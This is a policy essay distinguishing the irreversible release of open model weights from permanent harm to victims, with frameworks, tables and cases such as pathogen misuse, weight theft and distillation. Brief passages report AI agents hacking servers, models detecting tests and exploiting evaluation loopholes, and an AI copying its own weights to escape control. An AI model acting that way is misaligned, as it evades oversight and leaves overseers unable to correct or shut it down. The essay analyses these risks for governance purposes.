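# Irreversible release and irreversible harm in AI deployment decisions

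## Two questions about deploying a model: can the release be undone, and can the harm?

A developer deploys an AI model by making it available for use. Much of the argument over how to deploy the most capable models concerns their weights, the numbers that determine which output a model produces for a given input. Training sets these numbers as the model works through a very large number of examples. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes in its report on models with public weights that the training data and the model's architecture matter too. But anyone who has the weights and computers large enough to run them has a working model, and adapting it to a new purpose takes far less money and skill than training one from scratch.

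A developer can let people use a model without giving them the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from systems a company keeps to itself to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code.

- Internal use: only the developer's own staff run the model, and the developer can change it or switch it off at any time.
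- Hosted access: outsiders send requests to servers that the developer controls, through a website or a programming interface (API), and the developer can still patch the model, watch how people use it, shut out individual users or close it to everyone.
- Access for vetted users: the developer admits approved researchers or security firms, and can end their access if the model stays on its own servers, but must trust them to delete their copies if it gave them the weights.
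- Published weights: anyone may download the model, and the developer can issue a better version or take down its own download page but has no hold over the copies already made.

The developer of a hosted model controls access to it and can withdraw it after deployment, which means ending everyone's access. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because anyone can download the weights, then run and modify the model themselves.

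A developer can release the weights of a hosted model later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this asymmetry among the defining features of managing open-weight risk. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models. It describes how Z.AI left the irreversible step until last when releasing GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that releasing models in such steps should be the general rule, with each degree of openness dependent on demonstrated safety.

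### Safeguards, catastrophic harm and marginal risk

Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by keeping hazardous material out of its training data. Others operate outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, identity checks on customers, and monitoring that lets staff find and close abusive accounts.

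Users of an open-weight model can disable any external safety tool with trivial effort, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Trained refusals are also fragile, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. They rate filtering the training data as one of the most durable defences available, though a user can still give a filtered model the missing information. Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. People find prompts that get around refusals, and some developers sell a fine-tuning service that customers can use for the same purpose. How much open-weight and hosted models differ in practice is therefore an empirical question.

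Most misuse of AI, such as a scam that ruins one victim, is not catastrophic. Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass casualties, or the failure of systems on which a whole society depends. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, lists four risks that developers who sign it must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. "Catastrophic" describes the size of a harm, not whether it can be repaired. A country may recover from a catastrophic power failure within a month. A single murder can't be undone, but it is not catastrophic in this sense.

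Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of misuse, and finds that past studies had mostly failed to measure it. NTIA adopted a stricter version, in which a risk of open weights is marginal only if it is greater than each of three things: the same risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies and lesser models, and the risk from weights that are already public.

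How much risk a release seems to add can depend on which models it is compared with. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about level with DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models of the time. On this measure, gpt-oss-120b added little to what those two models already provided. But it might have added a good deal compared with a closed model that had working safeguards, because it provided nearly the same knowledge in a form that anyone could modify.

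Each release also raises the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a large increase in overall risk. NTIA similarly argues that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

### Bergen's two conditions

Philosophers of technology studied how to undo a deployment before the question arose for AI, and nuclear power was a hard case. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bergen (2017) begins by observing that laboratory work cannot reveal every hazard of a new technology. Some hazards are discovered only after the technology is introduced, so introducing it is a kind of experiment on society. Whoever runs such an experiment may learn that it should stop, and needs to have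 prepared for that.

For Bergen, being prepared means being able to stop the further development and deployment of the technology, and being able to undo the undesirable outcomes of what has already been done. A technology is fully reversible only if both are possible. In an earlier article, Bergen called these two abilities "constitutive" of reversibility because they define what the word means for a technology.

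The history of nuclear power shows why he needed two conditions. In the United States, rising costs and better-equipped opponents had halted the expansion of nuclear energy by the end of the 1970s, so it was possible to stop. But the waste remained, and high-level waste stays dangerous for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Meeting one condition can also make the other harder to meet. Partitioning and transmutation, a process under development, could in theory cut the lifetime of the waste to as little as 500 to 1,000 years, which would help with the second condition. But it would also need large, expensive plants that a country might later find very hard to abandon, which would make the first condition harder to meet.

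Bergen expected the conditions to apply to other technologies with uncertain risks, including biotechnology and information technology. However, his thesis discusses stopping a technology in terms of an authorised body that can order it, and he doubted that this fits technologies without central control, such as genetically modified seeds. The developer of a hosted model is such a body, but published weights are more like the seeds. Bergen's first condition concerns a whole technology, whereas a developer who withdraws a model stops only that model and not its competitors' models.

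### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

Suppose a developer deploys a model that can guide a person with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. This is the first risk listed in the EU's Code, and it includes both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the damage they can do. Someone makes a pathogen with the model's help and releases it. Investigators then trace the help back to the model and tell the developer.

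Bergen's first condition is now whether the developer can stop the model from helping the next attacker. The developer can do this with a hosted model by closing the account, adding a safeguard or withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is an incomplete remedy because the first attacker keeps any instructions the model has already given, but nobody else can get them from that source. If the model is open-weight, the developer can only warn people.

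The second condition concerns the people who caught the disease, and the mode of deployment makes no difference to it. Bergen ranks four ways of undoing an outcome, from best to worst. Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the system recover by itself, as when health workers destroy the remaining stock of the pathogen and patients get well. Reconstruction removes the source and rebuilds what was there before. Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it, which is roughly what quarantine does. Compensation pays the victims when nothing better is possible. It is the only option left when a patient has died, and the payment then goes to someone else. Bergen advises caution towards any claim that payment makes a technology more reversible.

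Combining the two answers gives four cases.

| | Every patient recovers | Some patients die |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer withdraws the model, and the harm heals. | The developer withdraws the model, but nobody can bring back the dead. |
| Open-weight model | The harm heals, but the model stays available to the next attacker. | Nobody can bring back the dead, and the model stays available to the next attacker. |

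A release is irreversible if the developer can no longer withdraw the model afterwards. A harm is permanent if nobody can repair or compensate for it, whatever happens to the model. The bottom left cell shows an irreversible release without permanent harm, and the top right cell shows permanent harm from a reversible release.

### One word for two claims

Discussions of open-weight models often use "irreversible" to describe both the release and the harm. A typical sentence might say that "open release is irreversible and the harms could be irreversible". The first claim is about copies of a file, and it holds for every open-weight release, including the release of a model too weak to hurt anyone. The second is about victims, and whether it holds depends on what happened to them. A death that a hosted model helped to cause would be just as irreversible. The sentence therefore seems to make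 two objections to open release, but only the first is specific to it.

The summary of the framework by Tse and colleagues includes the statement that "openness carries distinct, irreversible risks". Its examples are stripped safeguards, malicious repurposing, and distribution beyond the reach of anyone who could take responsibility. These all describe the release, and none is a harm that has already happened to someone, so they don't support reading "irreversible risks" as lasting damage to people.

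A second phrase, "difficult or impossible to reverse", causes the same trouble. In the body of the framework, it describes release and is one of the characteristics that contribute to risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* uses the same wording in its own list of contributing characteristics, but applies it to a risk that has "materialised", meaning that the harm has happened and has left changes that can be remedied only with extraordinary effort or not at all. A hosted model could therefore meet the Code's description but never the framework's.

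Other authors keep the two claims separate or connect them correctly. When Kapoor and colleagues write that open release of weights is irreversible, they mean that developers of open models have given up the ability to restrict or block access in response to misuse, which developers of closed models can in theory do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* connects this to harm, noting that the harm a dangerous model may cause is harder to mitigate because nobody can recall the weights. The connection is causal, in that an irreversible release may allow more harms to happen, but it does not affect whether a particular victim can recover.

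The distinction matters for deployment decisions because the remedies differ. If the worry is that the release is irreversible, the developer can host the model first, or open it in stages and watch what happens. If the worry is permanent harm, hosting alone is not enough, since the first attack carried out with a hosted model would still kill people. Stronger safeguards before any outsider gets access can help prevent that attack, as can checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Under the EU's Code, an incident is "resolved" only once the developer has taken measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related risks. When someone has died, the harm cannot be rectified, but the developer must still assess and mitigate the related risks.

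The distinction also affects what counts against open release. Under NTIA's first condition, a risk that arises equally from open and closed models is not marginal. A death is permanent whether the model was open or closed, so its permanence by itself is not a reason to withhold the weights. A defender of open release could go further and ask whether it matters that the release is irreversible, if the harm people fear most is permanent however the attacker got the model.

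## What it means that a release cannot be withdrawn

A release is irreversible when the developer can no longer end everyone's access to the model. A developer that publishes weights gives up this power and three others at once, and people who talk about "losing control" of a model usually don't distinguish between the four.

- Ending access: the developer can stop the model from running for everyone.
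- Correcting the model: the developer can swap in a safer version, and every user then gets the safer version.
- Seeing how people use it: the developer can scan requests and answers, and so can learn that somebody is misusing the model.
- Choosing who uses it: the developer can admit some people and refuse or expel others.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* repeats a list of five properties of open weights from Kapoor and colleagues. Users gain wider access, more freedom to customise the model, and the ability to adapt and run it on their own machines. The developer loses the ability to rescind access and the ability to monitor or moderate use. It helps to separate two kinds of moderation, correcting the model and choosing its users, because a developer may be able to do one and not the other.

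### A developer can have one power without another

Anthropic used three of these powers together in 2026. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company found that people had used its hosted model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards without withdrawing the model.

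In June of the same year, Anthropic had to disable two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department had told the company it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic restored Fable 5 nineteen days after the order, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It restored Mythos 5 sooner, but only for a list of approved US organisations, a restriction it could enforce.

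Other arrangements separate the powers in other ways.

| How the developer deploys the model | End everyone's access | Correct every copy in use | See how people use it | Choose who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with identity checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted, without identity checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by closing accounts |
| Hosted, with identity checks but no records of use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
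| Weights handed to vetted partners | Only if every partner deletes its copy | Only if every partner installs the update | Only what partners report | Once, when handing them over |
| Weights published | No | Only for people who install the update | No | No |

Only the first of the four powers determines whether a release is irreversible. The other three affect how a developer learns that it should withdraw a model, and whether it can try a milder measure first. For example, a developer that keeps no records of use might never learn that it should withdraw a dangerous model, even if it has full power to do so.

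### Copies, modified versions and independent hosts

A downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it down, and anyone who has it can copy it without loss of quality. Withdrawing the release would require every holder, including those the developer cannot identify, to delete every copy.

The chance of getting every copy of a model deleted falls quickly as more people hold the weights, and one surviving copy is enough for somebody to post it again. Suppose a developer gives the weights to three partners and later asks them to delete the files, and each has a 99% chance of complying. If they act independently, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99³, or about 97%. With 1,000 holders it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The true chance would be lower, since the people who want the model for an attack are the least likely to comply. Popular models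 have far more than 1,000 holders. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts downloads of Qwen, the open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, at over one billion by mid-2026. Downloads overstate the number of holders, because one person or server may fetch the same file many times, but almost certainly not by enough for the true number to be near 1,000.

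Users also modify the models they download by training them further, merging them with others or compressing them to fit smaller machines, and many publish the result. Qwen models form the base of roughly 40% of the new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open models. A derivative has a different name and different numbers in its files, so a search for the original will not find it, and deleting the original does not affect it. Tse and colleagues point out that one person's modification can give many others a model without safeguards, even if they lack the skill to make the modification themselves.

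Users do not need powerful computers of their own either, because any company can load published weights onto its servers and sell access to them. That company then has all four powers over its own customers, since it can log their requests, expel them, install a corrected version or shut down its service. But after publication no single organisation can do these things for all users at once, because a customer whom one host expels can go to another host in another country. Tse and colleagues describe this as the capacity for oversight moving from the original developer to the "downstream ecosystem".

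Developers cannot withdraw a published model with current technology, but this could change. Researchers are working on encrypted weights that would run only after authorised decryption, with the keys held in the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. A developer could then let anyone download the file and still refuse to unlock it. Tse and colleagues call such methods promising but note that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model. The hardware would also have to prevent users from extracting the decrypted weights, because anyone who did so could run the model without authorisation.

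### What people can still do after publication

Others can still act after a developer loses control of a released model. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right "chokepoints", the places that much of the traffic has to pass through. Governments and companies could act at several such places, through export controls or other means.

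Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a model, ask downloaders to identify themselves or search for derivatives. Tse and colleagues regard identity checks and monitoring, by these platforms and by the companies that deploy the models, as the main remaining ways to control a released model. But people re-upload models, and the platforms do not reliably apply the original's use restrictions to derivatives. A model removed from every large site can still circulate through small ones or pass directly between users.

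Licences give the developer a legal claim against people who use the model in forbidden ways. They work best on companies with assets and a reputation, and worst on governments and anonymous attackers. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models. Researchers in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

Governments can also put pressure on commercial hosts. The US debate in 2026 has included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table". More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning against broad restrictions. Such rules would affect a lot of ordinary use. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, account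 for roughly 61% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models. But someone planning an attack has more reason than most customers to avoid a host that keeps records.

Computing power is harder to do without. The largest open-weight models need substantial hardware and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) reviewed these proposals and found the underlying cybersecurity concerns credible, but concluded that restricting access would not stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities.

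All these measures make access harder, but how much that helps depends on who the attacker is. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI developer. Taking a model off the large websites may stop most ordinary users. It does little to stop a professional team that already has the weights and can strip the safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users can run. If removal cut the number of people with a working copy from 100,000 to 500, that would be a gain and could well prevent some attacks. The model would still not have been withdrawn, however, and the 500 would include the people who had tried hardest to keep it.

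### When a published model turns out to be too dangerous

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can recall released weights, and the framework by Tse and colleagues likewise calls open-weight releases "one-directional". The framework also covers what should happen if a developer discovers a model's dangers too late.

It sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model if the remaining risk would be broadly acceptable even after users modify the model. For a yellow-zone model, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by limiting access to vetted researchers or by offering the model through an API while evaluating whether to publish the weights. If a model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological weapons, the developer suspends the release. If a model moves into the red zone after publication,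 mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses" because the developer cannot reverse the release.

According to the framework, these responses would be mostly the measures just described, along with shared warnings about misuse and attempts to trace modified versions back to their source. Developers could also study abuse of comparable hosted models to infer what people may be doing with the published one. A red-zone model already in circulation would still be under weaker controls than the framework requires for a yellow-zone model before release, because nobody could restrict it to vetted users. The framework also leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model to cause harm.

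In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could be discovered only after deployment. A model can also enter the red zone without changing. Tse and colleagues set their thresholds partly by how well society can withstand the harm, so the same weights could be acceptable one year and unacceptable later if defences deteriorated.

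### Hard cases for the definition

In the examples so far, the developer decides whether to publish a model or host it. But a hosted model can escape the developer's control even if the developer never decides to publish it.

If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the developer keeps all four powers over its customers but has none over the thief. If the thief keeps the only stolen copy, investigators may find and destroy it, which would restore the developer's full control. If the thief posts the weights online, the release is as irreversible as if the developer had published them. The theft may also go unnoticed, and the developer will then wrongly believe that it can withdraw the model. A developer may intend to keep a model hosted, but its ability to withdraw the model depends on security.

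Imitation is a less clear case. A rival can send a hosted model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The second model acquires some of the first model's abilities, although the rival has never seen the first model's weights. US officials have alleged that Chinese developers did this to proprietary American models, and some of those officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. By the definition, this is not an irreversible release, because the original developer can still withdraw its own model, but doing so does not remove the abilities the imitation has acquired. If the imitator publishes its weights, those abilities are permanently available, and how much of the original has in effect been released depends on how good the copy is. If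 the developer of a hosted model keeps records of use, it can at least look for patterns of requests that suggest distillation and close the accounts behind them.

A user may also have saved dangerous instructions before the developer withdrew the model. Someone can pass these on as easily as a set of weights, and they are equally dangerous whatever their source. Just Security makes this point about export law with the example of a schematic for a missile guidance system, which would pose the same proliferation risk in a leaked document as in a chat window. Withdrawing the model cannot undo the disclosure, but it does prevent the user from asking that model why an experiment failed or how to adapt the method to different equipment. This matters a great deal if attackers need continuing help, but hardly at all if a single document is enough.

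An AI system might also copy its own weights to machines outside the developer's control. The developer would then lose all four powers over that copy, as with theft. Unlike a stolen file, which does nothing until somebody runs it, a system that had copied itself and found computing power might keep running and make more copies, which would make it harder to track down. Part of this scenario has already happened. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, as CBS News mentions. But breaking into a server is much easier than moving a frontier model onto it and keeping it running, because the weights take up a lot of space and need specialised hardware. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. If a model's weights were already public, an escaped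 copy would add almost nothing to the irreversibility of the release, though it could create a new danger.

Once better models appear, most users of a published model move on, websites may stop offering it, and the number of working copies falls. The release is still irreversible as long as anyone can get the weights, and an obsolete model can still be harmful. An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task, and an old open-weight model may suit the purpose better than a new hosted one that refuses to help. The old release matters less once a newer open-weight model has the same dangerous abilities, because recalling the old one would then achieve little even if it were possible.

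The same reasoning applies to hosted models. The National Law Review cites a July 2026 evaluation in which NIST, the US government's standards agency, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Opus 4.6, a hosted Anthropic model about six months older. Anthropic could withdraw Opus 4.6, but people would still have a model of about the same general ability.

### Irreversible in one situation and not in another

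These cases show that whether a release is irreversible depends on who has the weights, whether they would give them up, and whether anyone can make them do so. This can change even when the model stays the same. A developer can withdraw a model while the weights are only on its own servers, but it can lose that ability within days if someone steals them. A developer that publishes weights by mistake and takes the page down ten minutes later may have reversed the release, if nobody downloaded them.

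Under the strict definition, a developer either can end everyone's access or cannot. In practice the answer is often uncertain, and partial control can still be valuable. Copies held by three cooperative partners are a much smaller problem than copies held by a million strangers. Fewer people can use a model that requires a well-funded laboratory than one that runs on a laptop, although cheaper hardware narrows that gap every year. An imitation with a tenth of a model's abilities gives away less than one with nearly all of them. A developer deciding how to deploy a model should therefore ask how many people could keep using it after an attempted withdrawal, and what they could do with it.

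A release can be irreversible in this sense without causing harm. For example, a harmless chess program whose weights are on a million computers is as hard to recall as any model could be.

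## What it means that a harm is permanent

Whether a harm is permanent depends on what anyone can still do for the people it hurt, unlike the irreversibility of a release, which depends on who holds copies of a file. Calling a harm "irreversible" does not settle whether it is permanent, because in one sense every loss is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that time runs only one way, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government builds a highway in May, nobody can use the land for anything else that May, even if the government removes the road later.

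Whether a harm is irreversible depends on how narrowly it is described. A theft of forty dollars is reversible if the harm is losing the money, but irreversible if the harm is being without it on Tuesday. Under the narrower description, a chatbot that gives someone the wrong bus time also does irreversible harm, because the person can't get back the ten minutes spent waiting. If "irreversible" applies to both that wait and a murder, a developer can't base any decision on it.

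Requiring a loss to be permanent helps only a little in identifying which harms call for special precautions. A wisdom tooth never grows back, as Sunstein notes, but nobody takes special precautions for wisdom teeth. American courts face the same problem with preliminary injunctions, which are orders that stop somebody from acting until the court has decided the case. The person asking for the order must show that "irreparable harm" is likely, and the harm must also be serious.

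### A lost option, or a loss that nothing replaces

Sunstein finds two narrower meanings in what environmentalists say. The first comes from economics. In an example by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, the authorities must choose between preserving a virgin redwood forest and opening it to loggers, and they do not yet know what either choice is worth. They can still allow logging later if they preserve the forest now, but logging it now removes the option to preserve it, and Arrow and Fisher count that lost option as a cost of logging. Economists apply the same idea to unrecoverable spending, such as advertising.

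In the second meaning, which comes from environmental ethics, a harm is permanent when nothing can replace what was lost. When a species of tiger dies out, nothing else takes its place, and money is not the same kind of thing. Similarly, anyone who regarded a friendship or a child as interchangeable with a sum of money would misunderstand what a friendship or a child is. Sunstein does not claim that such goods are infinitely valuable, since people will pay only a limited amount to protect a species or to see their friends.

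Sunstein thinks the first meaning fits climate change best and the second fits extinction. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends both to public health, including antibiotic overuse and avian flu. In AI deployment, the first meaning fits irreversible release, because a developer who publishes weights gives up an option, and the second fits permanent harm, because nothing replaces a patient who dies.

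Permanent harm takes options away from its victims. In *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, Pols and Romijn (2017) argue that this loss is the core of what is wrong with permanent harm, because a community that has lost its land for good has fewer ways to survive and flourish.

### Irreversible for whom, and for how long

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics, almost everything that happens on a visible scale is irreversible, including coffee going cold, so this sense is nearly as broad as the one about passing time. The economic sense includes sunk costs, many of which harm nobody. The ordinary medical sense is closest to what matters for people hurt by an AI model. A doctor who calls a patient's blindness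 irreversible means that no treatment will restore their sight. That judgement is about one person and the treatments that exist, so a new operation could change it.

Scientists often use "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that made substantive use of irreversibility, reversibility or both. Of these, 74.7% gave no definition. The reviewers also found that "irreversible", a neutral term from physics, had come to imply a judgement, because environmental scientists generally apply it to changes they consider bad. Another 319 articles used the terms only in passing, and 38.1% of those contained a warning.

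Buhr and colleagues distinguish two uses of "irreversible", relative and categorical. A change is irreversible in the relative sense if it will outlast some period that people care about, even if it may reverse later. It is irreversible in the categorical sense if it can never be reversed, as with the extinction of a species.

Relative definitions can give different answers about the same event. In the glossary of its fifth assessment report, the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, compared the time a system needs to recover with the time the change took. In the sixth, it compared recovery time with the period of interest. Suppose a forest burns down in a day and grows back in sixty years. The change looks irreversible by the first comparison, but it is reversible by the second for someone planning over three centuries. Both glossaries also count only recovery through natural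 processes. That may suit a glacier, but for harms to people it would exclude recovery that depends on surgeons, banks or courts.

In *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) define irreversibility relative to whoever is affected, which avoids choosing one period for everybody. A change is irreversible for a person if its effects will last for that person's lifetime or longer, the person cannot undo them or acquire the means to, and the change destroys something the person has reason to consider irreplaceable. A parallel clause covers changes that create something, such as nuclear waste. One of their examples is a 99-year lease of Tanzanian farmland to foreign investors. The lease may be reversible for Tanzania, which will still exist when it runs out, but it is irreversible for the smallholders who farmed the land.

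### A working definition for harms from AI

These distinctions suggest defining a harm from an AI model as permanent if nobody could restore what the victims lost, or replace it with something that serves them equally well, within their lifetimes, even if every copy of the model disappeared.

The definition uses the victim's lifetime, as Pols and Romijn do, but unlike theirs, it counts a harm as permanent only if nobody can repair it. They would call a change locally irreversible if a community cannot undo it, even if an international effort could. Their approach helps identify who needs help, but a developer deciding how to deploy a model needs to know what everyone's combined efforts could achieve, including those of hospitals, insurers and governments.

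The broader test has a drawback, because people often fail to repair harm that they could repair. A fraud victim whose bank refuses to reimburse them may be poor for life, even though the harm was never permanent in the strict sense. A developer who expects that nobody will compensate the victim should therefore count the full loss.

Replacing a loss is different from compensating for it. Pols and Romijn borrow an example in which a loaf of bread compensates someone for the loss of a glass of water but does not quench their thirst. In their later article, someone's escargot tongs are broken and a new pair does the same job. The birth of one baby, however, does not reverse the murder of another. By this standard, a refund reverses the harm of a theft, but a payment to a bereaved family only compensates them for a death.

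The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in a 1987 case that Sunstein discusses. It said that money can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury, which is often permanent or at least long-lasting, but it refused to presume that every such injury is irreparable.

The last part of the definition, about every copy of the model disappearing, separates the harm from the release. After an irreversible release, the developer can't remove every copy, but we can still ask what would be left to repair if they could.

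Many harms are neither fully reversible nor fully permanent. Pols and Romijn treat reversibility as a scale, with few changes at either end, and note that there may be points on it where reversal suddenly becomes much harder. For example, someone may regain most of the use of an injured hand after several operations, in which case only the use they never regain is permanently lost.

### Permanent harm and catastrophic harm

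A harm can be permanent without being catastrophic, as a single death is. A severe recession may be catastrophic, but most people eventually find work again and most firms recover or are replaced by others, so the harm need not be permanent.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on the gravest risks from its models, defines "severe harm" by size alone, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Deaths are permanent, but economic damage on that scale could be mostly repairable, or it could include factories and savings that nobody ever replaces.

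Suppose a cyberattack on a country's banks causes a recession, and national income takes four years to return to its earlier path. Nobody can recover the goods that workers would have made in those years. But as with the lost afternoon of tennis, people can mostly make up for the loss, because they can buy similar goods with later income. The same recession may also cause permanent harms, such as the death of someone who could not afford treatment. Large events usually cause both kinds of harm, so an estimate of the total damage does not show how much of it will be permanent.

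### Harm that stops when access stops

A continuing harm lasts only as long as somebody keeps causing it. Suppose a group uses a hosted model to flood a hospital's phone lines with fake calls. The developer closes the group's accounts, the calls stop, and the hospital is back to normal by the evening.

If the group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the calls may go on for years, and the hospital's staff might reasonably describe the problem as permanent. By the definition, it is still a continuing harm, because the lines would clear if every copy of the model disappeared. The harm lasts because the developer cannot withdraw the model, but other people may be able to end it, for instance by blocking the calls or arresting the callers.

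A continuing harm can also cause permanent ones. If a patient dies because a real call does not get through, closing the accounts cannot undo that death, but it may prevent others.

### Harms that add up, and harm that can happen only once

Most kinds of permanent harm can happen again. If ten attacks kill fifty people each, the tenth was as much worth preventing as the first. Between attacks, the police can look for the attackers, laboratories can work on vaccines, and developers can strengthen the safeguards on the models they still control.

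A terminal harm can happen only once, because it removes the ability to respond. Human extinction is the clearest example. Buhr and colleagues use "terminal" more broadly, for any change that nobody can reverse, including the extinction of another species. People can still protect other species after losing one, so that loss is permanent but not terminal for people in the narrower sense. A collapse of civilisation would not be terminal either if the survivors later rebuilt, however many people had died.

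Some permanent harms weaken the ability to respond to later harms without removing it. Pols and Romijn point out that an irreversible harm often leaves a community less able to resist or recover from the next one. A community that has lost its wealth may be unable to afford repairs, so a harm that used to be reversible no longer is. An attack that killed many of a country's doctors would make a later epidemic deadlier. Repeated attacks can therefore do more total harm than they would have done separately. They can also do less, if people learn from the first attack how to stop the second.

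Terminal harm can also be relative to a group. An epidemic that killed every member of an isolated people would be terminal for them, but the rest of humanity could still act to prevent another such epidemic.

### Five cases

The definition gives clear answers in some cases and needs more care in others.

| Case | What nobody can restore | What people can restore | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
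| An attacker publishes a patient's medical record | The patient's privacy | Some consequences, such as a lost job | Yes |
| A thief empties a bank account and the bank refunds the customer | Usually nothing | The money | Yes |
| A company patches a software flaw that attackers have used | The secrecy of stolen files | Damaged systems, if backups exist | Yes, through another flaw |
| A pandemic ends | The lives of the dead and the health of some survivors | Schools, trade and the health of most patients | Yes |
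| People lose control over AI for good | Human control | Only what the AI systems allow | No |

A leaked medical record is a small-scale example of permanent harm, because a patient's medical history can't be replaced the way a bank card number can. The patient may have lost very little if only one discreet clerk saw the record. But once it has spread online, deleting it from the original page does not make people forget what they read.

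A court could award the patient money, but it would be hard to tell whether the sum was enough. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedies are inadequate. He adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is adequate.

A bank's refund fully replaces a customer's stolen money, because people value money for what they can buy with it. The refund moves the loss to the bank, which may never recover the money if nobody catches the thief. The theft could still cause permanent harm, for example if the customer died because they could not buy medicine during the week before the refund.

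A software flaw is a danger rather than a harm, and a patch removes the danger for everyone who installs it. Nobody can make attackers forget the flaw, but their knowledge is useless against a patched machine. With a leaked medical record, other people's knowledge is itself the harm. Instructions for making a pathogen fall somewhere between the two. Nobody can recall them once they have spread, but a good vaccine might protect people who receive it in time, roughly as a patch protects software.

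A pandemic ends when the disease stops spreading widely, but the deaths it caused cannot be undone. A pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic and permanent, but not terminal, because the survivors could prepare for the next one.

Loss of control is the hardest case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Staff might lose control of an AI system for only an hour, then cut its power and find nothing damaged, or the loss could last for as long as there are people.

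A lasting loss of control is a permanent harm, but the definition needs an exception to include it. Without one, the harm would count as continuing, because people would be in charge again if every copy of the AI disappeared. But the harm consists of nobody being able to make the copies disappear. So if a harm takes away everyone's power to stop the model, stopping the model does not count as a way of ending that harm. A lasting loss of control is also terminal, even if nobody has died, because people can no longer respond effectively.

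### How written rules use the idea

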